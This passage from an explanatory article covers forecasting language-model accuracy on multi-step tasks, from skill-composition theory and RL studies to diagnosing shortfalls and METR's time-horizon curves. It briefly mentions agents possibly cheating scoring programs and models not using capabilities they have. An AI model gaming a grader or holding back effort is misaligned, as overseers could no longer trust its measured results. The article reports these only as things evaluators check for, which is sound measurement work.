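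But the argument depends heavily on the topic. Without the factor r, by the same estimates, each set of five skills could appear about 31 times in the training text, and each set of six about 0.4 times. GPT-4 may therefore have read many of these combinations in texts about cooking or football and only had to apply them to sewing. That still takes some ability, but less than combining five skills for the first time.

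The estimate also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Rhetorical devices probably cluster in speeches and essays, which would make many combinations more common than the formula implies. GPT-4's training text is also secret, and if it were ten times as large as the public collection, the five-skill figure would rise from 7% to about 70%.

### A theory of why larger models combine more skills

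Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect larger models to combine more skills, including in combinations they have never seen. They use a random bipartite graph, which links each text to the k skills, drawn at random, that a reader needs to understand it.

One example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the word "because", and know something about demonstrations. A multiple-choice question, such as "Who feared violence?", tests whether a model has understood the sentence.

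The link to scale comes from a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The rest shrinks as models grow. Arora and Goyal use a published scaling law:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.61 is the unavoidable loss. If N and D both grow tenfold, the avoidable loss falls by about half.

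They then assume that mistakes on the comprehension questions fall at the same rate as the avoidable loss. Suppose a model fails on 10% of texts. Because the links between texts and skills are random, those failures can't all be concentrated in a large group of skills. If each text needs eight skills, their theorem guarantees that for at least 80% of the skills, the model fails on at most about 31% of the texts that need that skill.

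The argument extends from single skills to pairs by joining texts two at a time. A model fails on a joined text if it fails on either half, so a model with half the failure rate does about as well on joined texts as the old model did on single ones. The guarantee that held for the old model on single skills therefore holds for the new model on pairs. Each tenfold increase in scale halves the failure rate, and so doubles the number of skills that a model can combine equally well, from one to two, then four, then eight.

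The product rule gives the same exchange rate, since halving a small error rate makes room for about twice as many components.

In one illustration, a model that is good at 10,000 single skills after training on 10 billion tokens would handle most combinations of eight of those skills well after training on 10 trillion tokens. There are more than 10^27 such combinations, so the training data can't contain most of them.

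The theory has several limits, some of which Arora and Goyal acknowledge:

- It covers texts like those in the training data, and it concerns understanding them. Skill-Mix asks models to write unusual ones.
- It says nothing about which skills the model will learn. The guarantee above leaves out up to a fifth of them.
- It can't predict how fast the loss falls on a particular kind of text, such as mathematics.
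- Real texts tend to need related skills, while the theory draws them at random.

The gluing step is also a weakness when forecasting blended tasks, because it only puts two texts side by side. A model can handle a metaphor in one paragraph and a logical argument in the next without being able to fit both into one sentence.

The evidence from real models is mixed. GPT-4's lead over smaller models on Skill-Mix fits the theory, but Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap stayed near 40% as GPT-3 models grew. Their questions joined facts in ways that ordinary text rarely does, so the theory may not apply to them. The LLaMA-2 models are also an imperfect test, because all three sizes had the same training text and differed only in number of parameters.

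### Why composites start late and then rise quickly

The product rule implies that a composite score can stay near zero for a long time while its components improve. The table shows the product for 2, 5 and 10 components that all have the same accuracy.

| Each component | 2 components | 5 components | 10 components |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
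| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Accuracy on the ten-component task rises by about three percentage points when accuracy on each component improves from 0.50 to 0.70, and by 55 points when it improves from 0.90 to 0.99.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed this during training. They trained a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles and triangles that were large or small and red or blue, but the training images left out some combinations. After about 20 passes through the training data, the model could draw missing combinations that differed from a training image in one feature. It suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two features, after about 40 passes.

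Most of the training images were red, and the model was slow to learn to change the colour reliably, which held it back even after it had learned shape and size. The component a model learns most slowly similarly limits its accuracy on a composite task. If nine components have an accuracy of 0.99 and one has 0.50, their product is only 0.46.

Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that three automatic classifiers gave for the right shape, colour and size. That score jumped, while a score that added the three probabilities rose smoothly, so some of the jump comes from the choice to multiply. In a further test on photographs of faces, combinations appeared in mostly the same order, with one exception that they attribute to an imbalance between men and women in the data.

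They also describe the process with a simple formula. Suppose a task needs n abilities, and the model has a chance p of learning each one in any step of training. If it learns them independently and never forgets, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 0.01, the chance reaches one half after about 69 steps for one ability, 122 for two, 203 for five and 269 for ten. The delay grows slowly, because doubling the number of abilities adds at most about 69 steps.

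Under the formula, a set of ten abilities takes about 296 steps to go from a 10% chance to a 90% chance, which is slower than the 219 or so steps for a single ability. Its rise looks sudden because its chance is still only 1% after 100 steps, when the chance for a single ability is 63%.

Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps in accuracy on composite tasks are real. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute many of them to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets steadily better at each digit of a sum, the share of sums it gets entirely right stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while a score that gives partial credit rises smoothly.

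The Skill-Mix results show the same contrast. When three skills were requested, the average share that LLaMA-2 showed rose from 25% for the 7B version to 37% for 13B and 46% for 70B, with no credit for texts that broke another rule. The share of texts that got full marks showed no clear progress, at 0%, 5% and 2%.

Okawa and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call the smooth score deceptive because a model with most but not all of the abilities a task needs still can't do the task. For the invoice company, a record with four of five steps right is still wrong. The two views are compatible, since the jump matters to anyone who needs the whole task, and someone who tracks the components can often predict it.

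Suppose the error rate on every component halves every six months, starting from 50%. After 18 months, accuracy on each component is 94%, and the product for ten components has risen from 0.1% to 52%. Over the next year, accuracy on each component rises only five points, which could look like stagnation, while the product rises 33 points. Under the product rule, doubling the number of components delays a task by about one halving of the error rate. Accuracy on a ten-component task would therefore pass 50% about six months after accuracy on a five-component task.

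Component tests become less informative as component accuracy rises, even though small differences in that accuracy then matter more. A test with 100 questions can hardly distinguish an accuracy of 0.95 from 0.99, yet those figures imply accuracies of 0.60 and 0.90 on a task that combines ten components. Forecasters therefore need larger or harder component tests as models improve.

### Training on short combinations

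These forecasts assume that composites keep the same relation to the product baseline as components improve, but training can change that relation. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B on Skill-Mix texts by GPT-4 that had earned full marks. They trained separate versions on texts with one skill, with one or two, and with one to three. The table shows how often each version earned full marks.

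| Skills in each training text | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 46% | 24% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One | 88% | 27% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two | 96% | 51% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| One to three | 96% | 65% | 33% | 15% | 6% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the single-skill score, to 88%, but raised the score on pairs by only three points. Squaring 88% gives a baseline of 77% for pairs, which is too high because each score counts the best of three attempts. If all skills were equally hard, a single attempt at one skill would succeed about 51% of the time. At least one of three attempts at a pair would then succeed about 59% of the time, compared with the model's score of 27%.

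The versions trained on combinations could combine more skills than any of their training texts contained, but the benefit shrank quickly as the number of skills grew. After training on texts with up to two skills, LLaMA-2 13B improved on combinations of three skills but hardly at all on combinations of four. Mistral 7B, another small model, did better, getting full marks on 16% of four-skill combinations after the same training.

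Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover this result, because it deals only with combinations no larger than those in the training texts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to combine skills. Their evidence is that training on combinations of literary and rhetorical skills also helped with logic, common sense and other groups. LLaMA-2 13B improved from 4% to 37% at combining three skills from those groups, although the extra training had included those skills only one at a time.

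GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured writing that resembled its own. Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus and found the same pattern. They did not repeat the training runs, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of functions that each change a string of characters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two functions in a row. The model learned to apply pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues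 add that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry when they trained a small model on data structures such as arrays (lists of values) and search trees. One version practised single operations, such as inserting a number into an array. Another practised sequences of operations and earned a reward only if the final result was right. The second version was about as good as the first at single operations and much better at sequences. In a pilot test with software tools, practice on single tool calls again transferred poorly to requests that needed several calls.

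They explain the asymmetry with a limit on failures:

P(the whole task fails) ≤ C × e

The task's failure rate is at most C × e, where e is the error rate on single operations in training. C is at least the number of steps, and it grows when training gives poor coverage of the situations that arise in the middle of a task. With 20 steps, a 1% error rate and perfect coverage, the task fails at most 20% of the time, which matches the worst case for dependent failures. If a situation that arises throughout the task is five times rarer in training than in the task, C rises to 100 and the limit becomes 100%, which is useless. Single-operation training never includes situations in which several different operations are ready to carry out at the same time, so even perfect component scores guarantee nothing about those situations.

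Mathematics problems show a similar pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on isolated skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Training on pairs of problems helps more. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one feeds the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after the same kind of training on single problems. The gain was 20 points for a 30-billion-parameter model. The *R-Horizon* training results support the same conclusion.

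Results differ on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part algebra problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part problems. Otherwise the model didn't improve, even though it knew the individual skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

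A likely reason is that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward when the model rarely succeeds. A model that gets each of four steps right 40% of the time completes all four in fewer than 3% of attempts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, a model trained with reinforcement learning from the start stayed below 3% accuracy. Training first on worked examples of compositions raised accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%, with half as much training in total.

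The way a task's components fit together can matter as much as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved larger puzzles than they had practised, and puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. They learned to combine two halves of similar size before they learned long, lopsided sequences, and some lopsided structures remained hard even at the same depth. A model may therefore learn to do one task before another, even if both have the same number of components and its component scores are the same for both.

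## Finding out why a composite falls short

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent on 1,000 complete invoices and it gets 680 right, which is 12.5 points below the forecast of 0.805. Linked failures can't explain the shortfall, because they could not push accuracy below 0.79 on their own. If the company also tested each step 1,000 times, chance isn't a plausible explanation either. The company can look for the cause with five checks.

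| Check | Telling result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read rejected answers by hand | Many are right | The grader or the answer key | Correct it, then regrade the component tests too |
| Retest each step with the whole job's text in front of the agent | One step does worse than it did alone | Distracting text or a missing cue | Cut the text or repeat the instruction beside the step |
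| Supply the intermediate answers one by one | Accuracy jumps after one of them | That step, or a failure to see that the job needs it | Improve the step or write it into the plan |
| Run each step in a separate call | Accuracy returns to the baseline | Steps interfere within one conversation | Keep the calls separate |
| Raise the token budget | Accuracy rises | The agent runs out of room | Pay for the larger budget or shorten the job |

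The grading check comes first because a faulty grader distorts every later check. The token budget check comes last because a model with extra tokens can redo a step it got wrong, which hides the weak step without fixing it.

Each check should change one thing, and the company should rerun the unchanged job alongside it. Retesting only the failures makes any change look like an improvement, because some of them would succeed on a retry anyway. Wang and colleagues selected 35 mathematics problems that a model had failed on all four attempts. Given eight more attempts at each, with no help, the model solved 16 of them at least once. With 1,000 invoices in each run, a difference of about four percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but with 200 the difference has to be about nine.

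### Grading errors

A composite answer is often longer and messier than a component answer, so a strict grader may reject more right answers on the composite. Liu and colleagues found an extreme case in audio models. They played each model a clip with two spoken mathematics questions, one in a man's voice and one in a woman's, and asked it to answer one speaker's question and put the answer between tags. MiniCPM-o scored 26% with a strict grader that read only the text between the tags, and 93% with a lenient grader, another language model that looked for the intended answer anywhere in the reply.

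MiniCPM-o scored about 89% under both graders when it answered both questions without having to choose a speaker. On the composite, where it also had to choose one, its score would drop by more than 60 points under the strict grader and not at all under the lenient one. Across all the tasks, MiniCPM-o followed the required format in 93% of its replies to component tests and 55% to composites. If other software reads the tags, a misplaced answer is still a failure, but the company can fix it by enforcing the output format.

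Lenient graders make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues graded 997 answers with both a strict program that checks mathematical equivalence and a lenient model, GPT-5.5. In 12.7% of cases, GPT-5.5 accepted an answer that the program had rejected. People examined 34 disagreements and attributed about two thirds to errors by the program or in the answer key. The rest were GPT-5.5's errors, mostly giving credit for unfinished work. A tester can run both graders and read only the answers on which they disagree.

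In the invoice example, the company reads 100 of the 320 rejected records and finds that 10 are correct. That suggests about 32 of the 320 are correct, which raises the measured accuracy to 0.71. The component tests have no such grading errors, so a shortfall of about nine points remains.

### Retesting a step inside the job

To find out how much the rest of the task affects a step, the tester repeats that step's component test with the surrounding material included and correct results supplied for the earlier steps.

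Alazraki and colleagues compared models' accuracy on whole questions with their accuracy on the separate steps, using *AgentCoMa*, whose questions join a common-sense choice to one arithmetic operation. In one question, the model is given the sizes of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and must work out how many square metres of floor to mop. They tested 61 models on 180 such questions and examined 16 of the models more closely. On average, those 16 got both steps right on 80% of questions when the steps were given separately, but got only 51% of the whole questions right.

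The difference is 29 points. The compositionality gap is the share of questions the model gets wrong among those whose steps it can do. It is at least 36%, because even if every right answer came from such a question, the model would still have failed 29 of every 80 of them.

Models trained to reason at length did no better. The average difference was 27 points for the six ordinary chat models, 28 for the five reasoning models trained mainly on worked examples, and 32 for the five trained mainly with reinforcement learning. Forty-five crowd-workers without calculators got both steps right on 79% of questions and the whole question right on 83%. The four-point difference means little because different people answered the steps and the whole questions, but people evidently didn't find it hard to combine the steps.

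For the retest, Alazraki and colleagues added the numbers from the whole question to the common-sense step, so the model saw all the measurements when deciding which floors could be mopped. The arithmetic step already contained the full text. Average accuracy on the common-sense step fell from 88% to 81%. Using the new score lowers the product baseline from 80% to 73%, so the extra text explains about a fifth of the shortfall.

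Mixing two kinds of reasoning seems to contribute to the shortfall. On Bamboogle, which joins two facts, the same models got both steps right on 53% of questions and the whole question right on 52%. On MultiArith, which joins two arithmetic steps, the two figures differed by less than one point. However, the models in the main *AgentCoMa* results date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

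The invoice company retested each step with the whole job's text in view. The agent spotted the applicable rule on 80% of invoices instead of 90%, and its other steps were as accurate as before. Multiplying the new step accuracies gives 0.72, close to the corrected score of 0.71. The company now knows which step causes the shortfall, but not why that step became less accurate. If every step had stayed as accurate as before, the company would have had to look for a step missing from its list, such as carrying a figure forward.

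### Supplying the intermediate answers

If the agent receives the right answer to one step, that step's accuracy drops out of the product. Supplying the right order should therefore raise the invoice agent's accuracy from 0.71 to about 0.75, which is 0.71 divided by 0.95. Supplying the applicable rule should raise it to 0.79 if the agent spots the rule 90% of the time, and to 0.89 if it does so only 80% of the time. A larger increase than expected means the step is less accurate inside the job than it was alone. If accuracy barely improves even when the agent has every intermediate answer, the agent is failing to use those answers correctly.

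Giving the agent an intermediate answer also reveals part of the plan, because it reminds the agent that the step exists. It therefore helps to give the agent the list of steps first, without their answers.

Wang and colleagues use a test called OracleLadder to find out why a model falls short on a composite problem. For each mathematics problem, GPT-5.4 read a reference solution and wrote a *roadmap* of intermediate questions, called *milestones*, with an answer to each. The roadmap left out the final step, which joins the results, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. The model under test tried the milestones separately, eight times each, and passed if it got every one right at least once. It then tried the whole problem eight times each with no help, with the roadmap, and with both the roadmap and the milestone answers.

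The table shows how two of the six models did on 354 problems. Llama is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3.

| Every milestone solved alone? | Least help that led to a right answer | Category | gpt-oss-20b | Llama |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | None | Solved directly | 161 | 52 |
| Yes | Roadmap | Roadmap gap | 33 | 38 |
| Yes | Roadmap and answers | Milestone-execution gap | 14 | 21 |
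| Yes | No help was enough | Composition gap | 118 | 171 |
| No | Roadmap, or roadmap and answers | Missing-milestone gap | 6 | 15 |
| No | No help was enough | Capability gap | 22 | 57 |

The composition gap was the largest category of failure for all six models, which ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. It covered 33% to 48% of the problems. Training to raise accuracy barely reduced it. After reinforcement learning, two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 and 18 points on a separate set of hard mathematics problems, but their composition gaps shrank only from 171 problems to 155 and 167.

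Wang and colleagues selected the problems to show this kind of failure, so these percentages are not general failure rates. From 1,024 problems with valid roadmaps, they kept the 731 on which the original Qwen model failed the whole problem eight times but solved each milestone at least once, and then the 354 of those with at least two milestones. A later experiment used problems from two other sources, and the only selection criterion was that a related model, Qwen3-8B, had failed them. The composition gap appeared in none of the 35 problems from one source and one of the 38 from the other. These problems also had more and harder milestones, and the model almost never solved all of a problem's milestones.

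The milestone test is also weak, because the model only has to get a milestone right once in eight attempts. A problem can therefore fall into the composition category when the model is just weak at that kind of mathematics. Longer roadmaps make the test harder to pass. When a different model wrote roadmaps for 39 of the problems, with about seven milestones each instead of two, gpt-oss-20b passed the test on 2 of them instead of 35, and none of the 12 problems in its composition category stayed there.

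### What was in the composition category

Some of the failures were grading errors. GPT-5.5 reviewed the problems in each model's composition category and attributed 22–29% of the failures to faults in the grader, the answer format or the answer key. Without those problems, the category covers 24–37% of the 354 problems.

Two of the researchers also read 100 problems that one of the trained Qwen models had failed even with every kind of help. In 50, the roadmap lacked a necessary step. Another 26 had a faulty answer key, five were too hard for the model, and one had a milestone that made no sense on its own. The other 18 looked like genuine failures to combine the steps. The two readers agreed only moderately. If the sample is typical, such failures make up about 10% of the 354 problems for this model, compared with the 47% in its composition category.

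Even that may be too high. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the milestone answers, it solved 16 of those 18 problems at least once in eight tries, and five of the 18 had wrong answer keys. The clearest failure was a problem whose two milestones Qwen3-8B solved every time. When given both milestone answers, it failed the whole problem in all eight tries, while gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight with the same help.

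A small test on programming problems suggests why complete roadmaps matter. A strong model split ten problems into small functions, and Wang and colleagues accepted a split only if the complete program built from those functions passed the tests. Qwen3-8B passed in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41% with a plan, and 89% when it also had the working functions. With the functions, it solved every problem at least once, so no problem counted as a composition failure. The test covered only ten problems, and working functions give more help than a list of numbers, but a missing step could not be mistaken for a composition failure.

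The mathematics test also separates the effect of a plan from the effect of the answers. Given a roadmap as its plan, gpt-oss-20b solved 183 problems, up from 161 without help. It solved 194 when it also had the right milestone answers, and 187 when it had the right roadmap with answers taken from other problems. The difference between 194 and 187 could easily be chance, so most of the improvement came from the plan. Llama depended more on the answers, solving 100 problems when they were right and 73 when they were wrong. For a model like gpt-oss-20b, a better plan in the prompt may help more than practice on the separate steps.

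### Separate calls and larger budgets

The company can run each step in a separate call, starting a new conversation each time and using a program to pass the result on. If accuracy returns to the baseline, the steps were interfering with one another when they shared a conversation, which may also explain some of the interference errors in *CODEWALK*. For a model that answers at once, separate calls also make it write down the intermediate answer. If accuracy stays low, the component tests were probably easier than the real steps, or the program drops something a later step needs.

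Asking for separate steps within one reply is a weaker remedy. When Alazraki and colleagues used the self-ask prompt, the average gap between accuracy on both steps and accuracy on the whole question fell only from 29 points to 27. But the whole question stayed in the model's context throughout, so separate calls might still help.

The invoice agent spots the rule about 90% of the time when that step runs in a separate call containing only the invoice details and the company's rules. Accuracy on the whole job then returns to about 80%. The company could keep the separate call, or find which part of the long conversation distracts the agent and remove it.

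The token budget can change a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues ran their test with limits of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens per reply. At the lower limit, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 141 problems with or without help and ranked fifth of the six models. At the higher limit, it solved 183 and ranked second. In a sample of 50 problems, 54% of its unaided attempts had hit the lower limit without giving an answer, compared with 0.5% of Llama's. The larger budget made almost no difference to Llama's results.

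Counting cut-off replies is therefore an easy way to decide whether to try a higher token limit. The same count would be useful for *AgentCoMa*, which allowed 2,048 tokens per reply. Alazraki and colleagues considered this generous for two easy steps, but some reasoning models write much longer replies, so cut-off answers may account for some of those models' failures.

### Different causes in different models

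Two models with similar composite scores can need different fixes. Liu and colleagues tested four open audio models on each stage of the two-question task. The models had to recognise the speakers, say which of the two recordings matched a description, and answer both questions. With lenient grading, the models answered mathematical and factual questions less accurately in the composite than when the questions were asked alone in 39 of 40 combinations of model, question type and cue, by an average of 26.7 points.

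The table shows the results for mathematics questions when the cue was the speaker's gender. The baseline is the accuracy at picking the recording multiplied by the accuracy at answering the questions.

| Model | Recognises gender | Picks the recording | Answers the questions | Baseline | Composite, lenient grader | Composite, strict grader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95% | 77% | 82% | 63% | 48% | 42% |
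| MiniCPM-o | 99% | 95% | 89% | 84% | 93% | 26% |
| MiMo-Audio | 83% | 66% | 83% | 55% | 46% | 42% |
| Kimi-Audio | 85% | 72% | 83% | 60% | 38% | 11% |

MiniCPM-o's only problem here is its output format. MiMo-Audio's main problem is picking the right recording, where random guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy is 37 points lower on the composite than on the separate questions, and picking accounts for 28 of those points. Separating the speakers with software before the audio reaches the model would probably help it most. Kimi-Audio loses about as much accuracy after picking the recording as it does by picking the wrong one, so separating the speakers would solve only about half of its problem. Qwen2.5-Omni recognises the speakers almost perfectly but still picks the wrong recording nearly a quarter of the time, so a recognition test alone would miss one of its main weaknesses.

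The same remedy can also help one model and harm another. Liu and colleagues asked the models to find the right recording, write out its question and then answer it. With lenient grading, MiMo-Audio gained 21 points on the mathematics questions, averaged over all the cues, while Qwen2.5-Omni lost 11. The models also tended to favour the recording in one of the two positions, especially when the cue was a faint background sound. A tester can detect this by swapping the recordings.

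### Skills a model has but does not use

A model may also do worse on a composite because it puts less effort into a step than it could. Everitt and colleagues found that models took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was only part of a larger job. To test for this, they use a model's errors on the subtasks to simulate its result on the whole task, then compare that with its actual result. They attribute any shortfall to capability that the model has but doesn't use, and call the degree to which a model uses its capabilities *goal-directedness*. Suppose random choices would give a tower 30 cm tall, the simulation predicts 40 cm, and the model builds one of 36 cm. The model has then achieved 60% of the improvement over random choices that its measured skills allow.

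Most of the models they tested fell short of full use. Prompts that urged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

The remainder can also include failures to combine skills. The simulation always picks the two blocks with the largest estimates, but a real model might measure every block carefully and then confuse two of them. Its tower would be too short even though it had fully used its measuring skill. The number of measurements is stronger evidence of unused capability, because a model can take another measurement without combining anything. To separate the two explanations, a tester could require the model to take as many measurements in the larger task as it does when measuring is its only task. If the tower then reaches the predicted height, the model had been measuring too little. If it is still too short, something goes wrong when the model uses its estimates.

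Effort can't be counted this way on many tasks. In the floor-mopping question, a model that correctly answers that carpets can't be mopped might still add the two areas and give 36.5 square metres instead of 14. Alazraki and colleagues identified the neurons (small computing units inside the model) that contributed most to the answers in two small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for whole questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step and by 3% with those for the common-sense step. This suggests that the model handles the question as pure arithmetic. It doesn't show whether the model could apply common sense with a different prompt or whether it can't use both skills at once.

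Reminders can help distinguish these cases if they contain no information about the particular problem. OracleLadder included one, advising the model to break the problem into steps, solve each carefully and check its work. With this advice, gpt-oss-20b solved 164 problems instead of 161, and Llama solved 60 instead of 52. The roadmap for the specific problem raised the totals to 183 and 94, so on most of these problems the models needed more than general advice to take care. A specific reminder is harder to interpret, because telling the invoice agent to look for large payments both prompts it to use a skill and gives it a step it may not have worked out for itself.

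A forecaster can use the measured composite accuracy without knowing why it is low, unless the prompt or the model changes. A model that has a skill but doesn't use it may start using it after one sentence is added to the prompt, while a model that fails to combine its skills may need more training. So if a model's component scores are high and nobody has tried to get it to use those skills, a low composite score is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

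## Extending the prediction to long agent tasks

Suppose the company gives its agent the new job of finding out why last quarter's payments don't match the bank statement. Nobody can list the steps in advance, because what the agent finds first determines where it should look next. A forecaster can still estimate how long the job would take a skilled person, and use that length in place of the number of steps, since longer jobs usually contain more steps.

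METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built a widely used measure on this idea. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

### Timing tasks on people

METR uses over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can mark the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average do most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For some tasks, it has only an expert's estimate of the time.

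An agent then tries each task six times, and people review any run in which it may have cheated the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. T is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

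Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first measurements, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 1, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The curve predicts a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR excludes work that can easily be divided up. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the curve doesn't cover bundles of unrelated problems.

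### Where the measurements stand

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure their horizons well. The larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of them had measured human times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated.

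Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If b is 1, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the forecast for an eight-hour job is 60%, but the ends of the confidence interval give 40% and 89%. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was extremely noisy, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

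METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to locate the curve, and a model that completes nearly everything leaves too few failures. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

A newer task set followed in November, with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes those figures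 from another news outlet, so they are best treated as approximate.

The update also covers tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have very different chances of success on two jobs that take a person equally long, and the horizon measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to jobs like the payments investigation, where part of the difficulty is deciding what matters.

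### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggests a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. He proposes that an agent has a roughly constant *hazard rate*, the term in survival analysis for the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. Time here is measured in the minutes a person would need for the task.

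If the hazard is h per minute, the agent gets through t minutes of work with probability (1 − h)^t. This is the same exponential decay that the product rule gives for a chain of equally reliable steps. The 50% horizon T is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T)

An agent with a one-hour half-life has a hazard rate of about 1.15% per minute. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, because each doubling of the length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

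The way the forecaster divides the task does not change the predicted chance of success. One 60-minute task has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed, so the forecast would need only the total length and the half-life.

A constant hazard also fixes the ratio between the horizons for different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves through METR's results for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curves and others worse. Overall they fitted roughly as well, with one parameter instead of two, though he had not run a formal statistical comparison.

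Ord tentatively concludes from this fit that agents may fail because long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, where failing any one fails the whole task, and because agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. A long task would then be a series system, and its length could replace the list of steps in the product rule.

The fit is only indirect evidence for this. A chain of subtasks produces an exponential curve, but so could a set of tasks in which the agent always completes the easy ones and never the hard ones, if hard tasks become more common with length at the right rate. Ord also noticed that people don't follow the exponential. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting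 their mistakes, or that the data may combine people of different ability.

### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter k:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard model. The hazard rises with time if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. It is proportional to t^(k − 1), so with k at 0.6 the hazard at four hours is 57% of the hazard at one hour.

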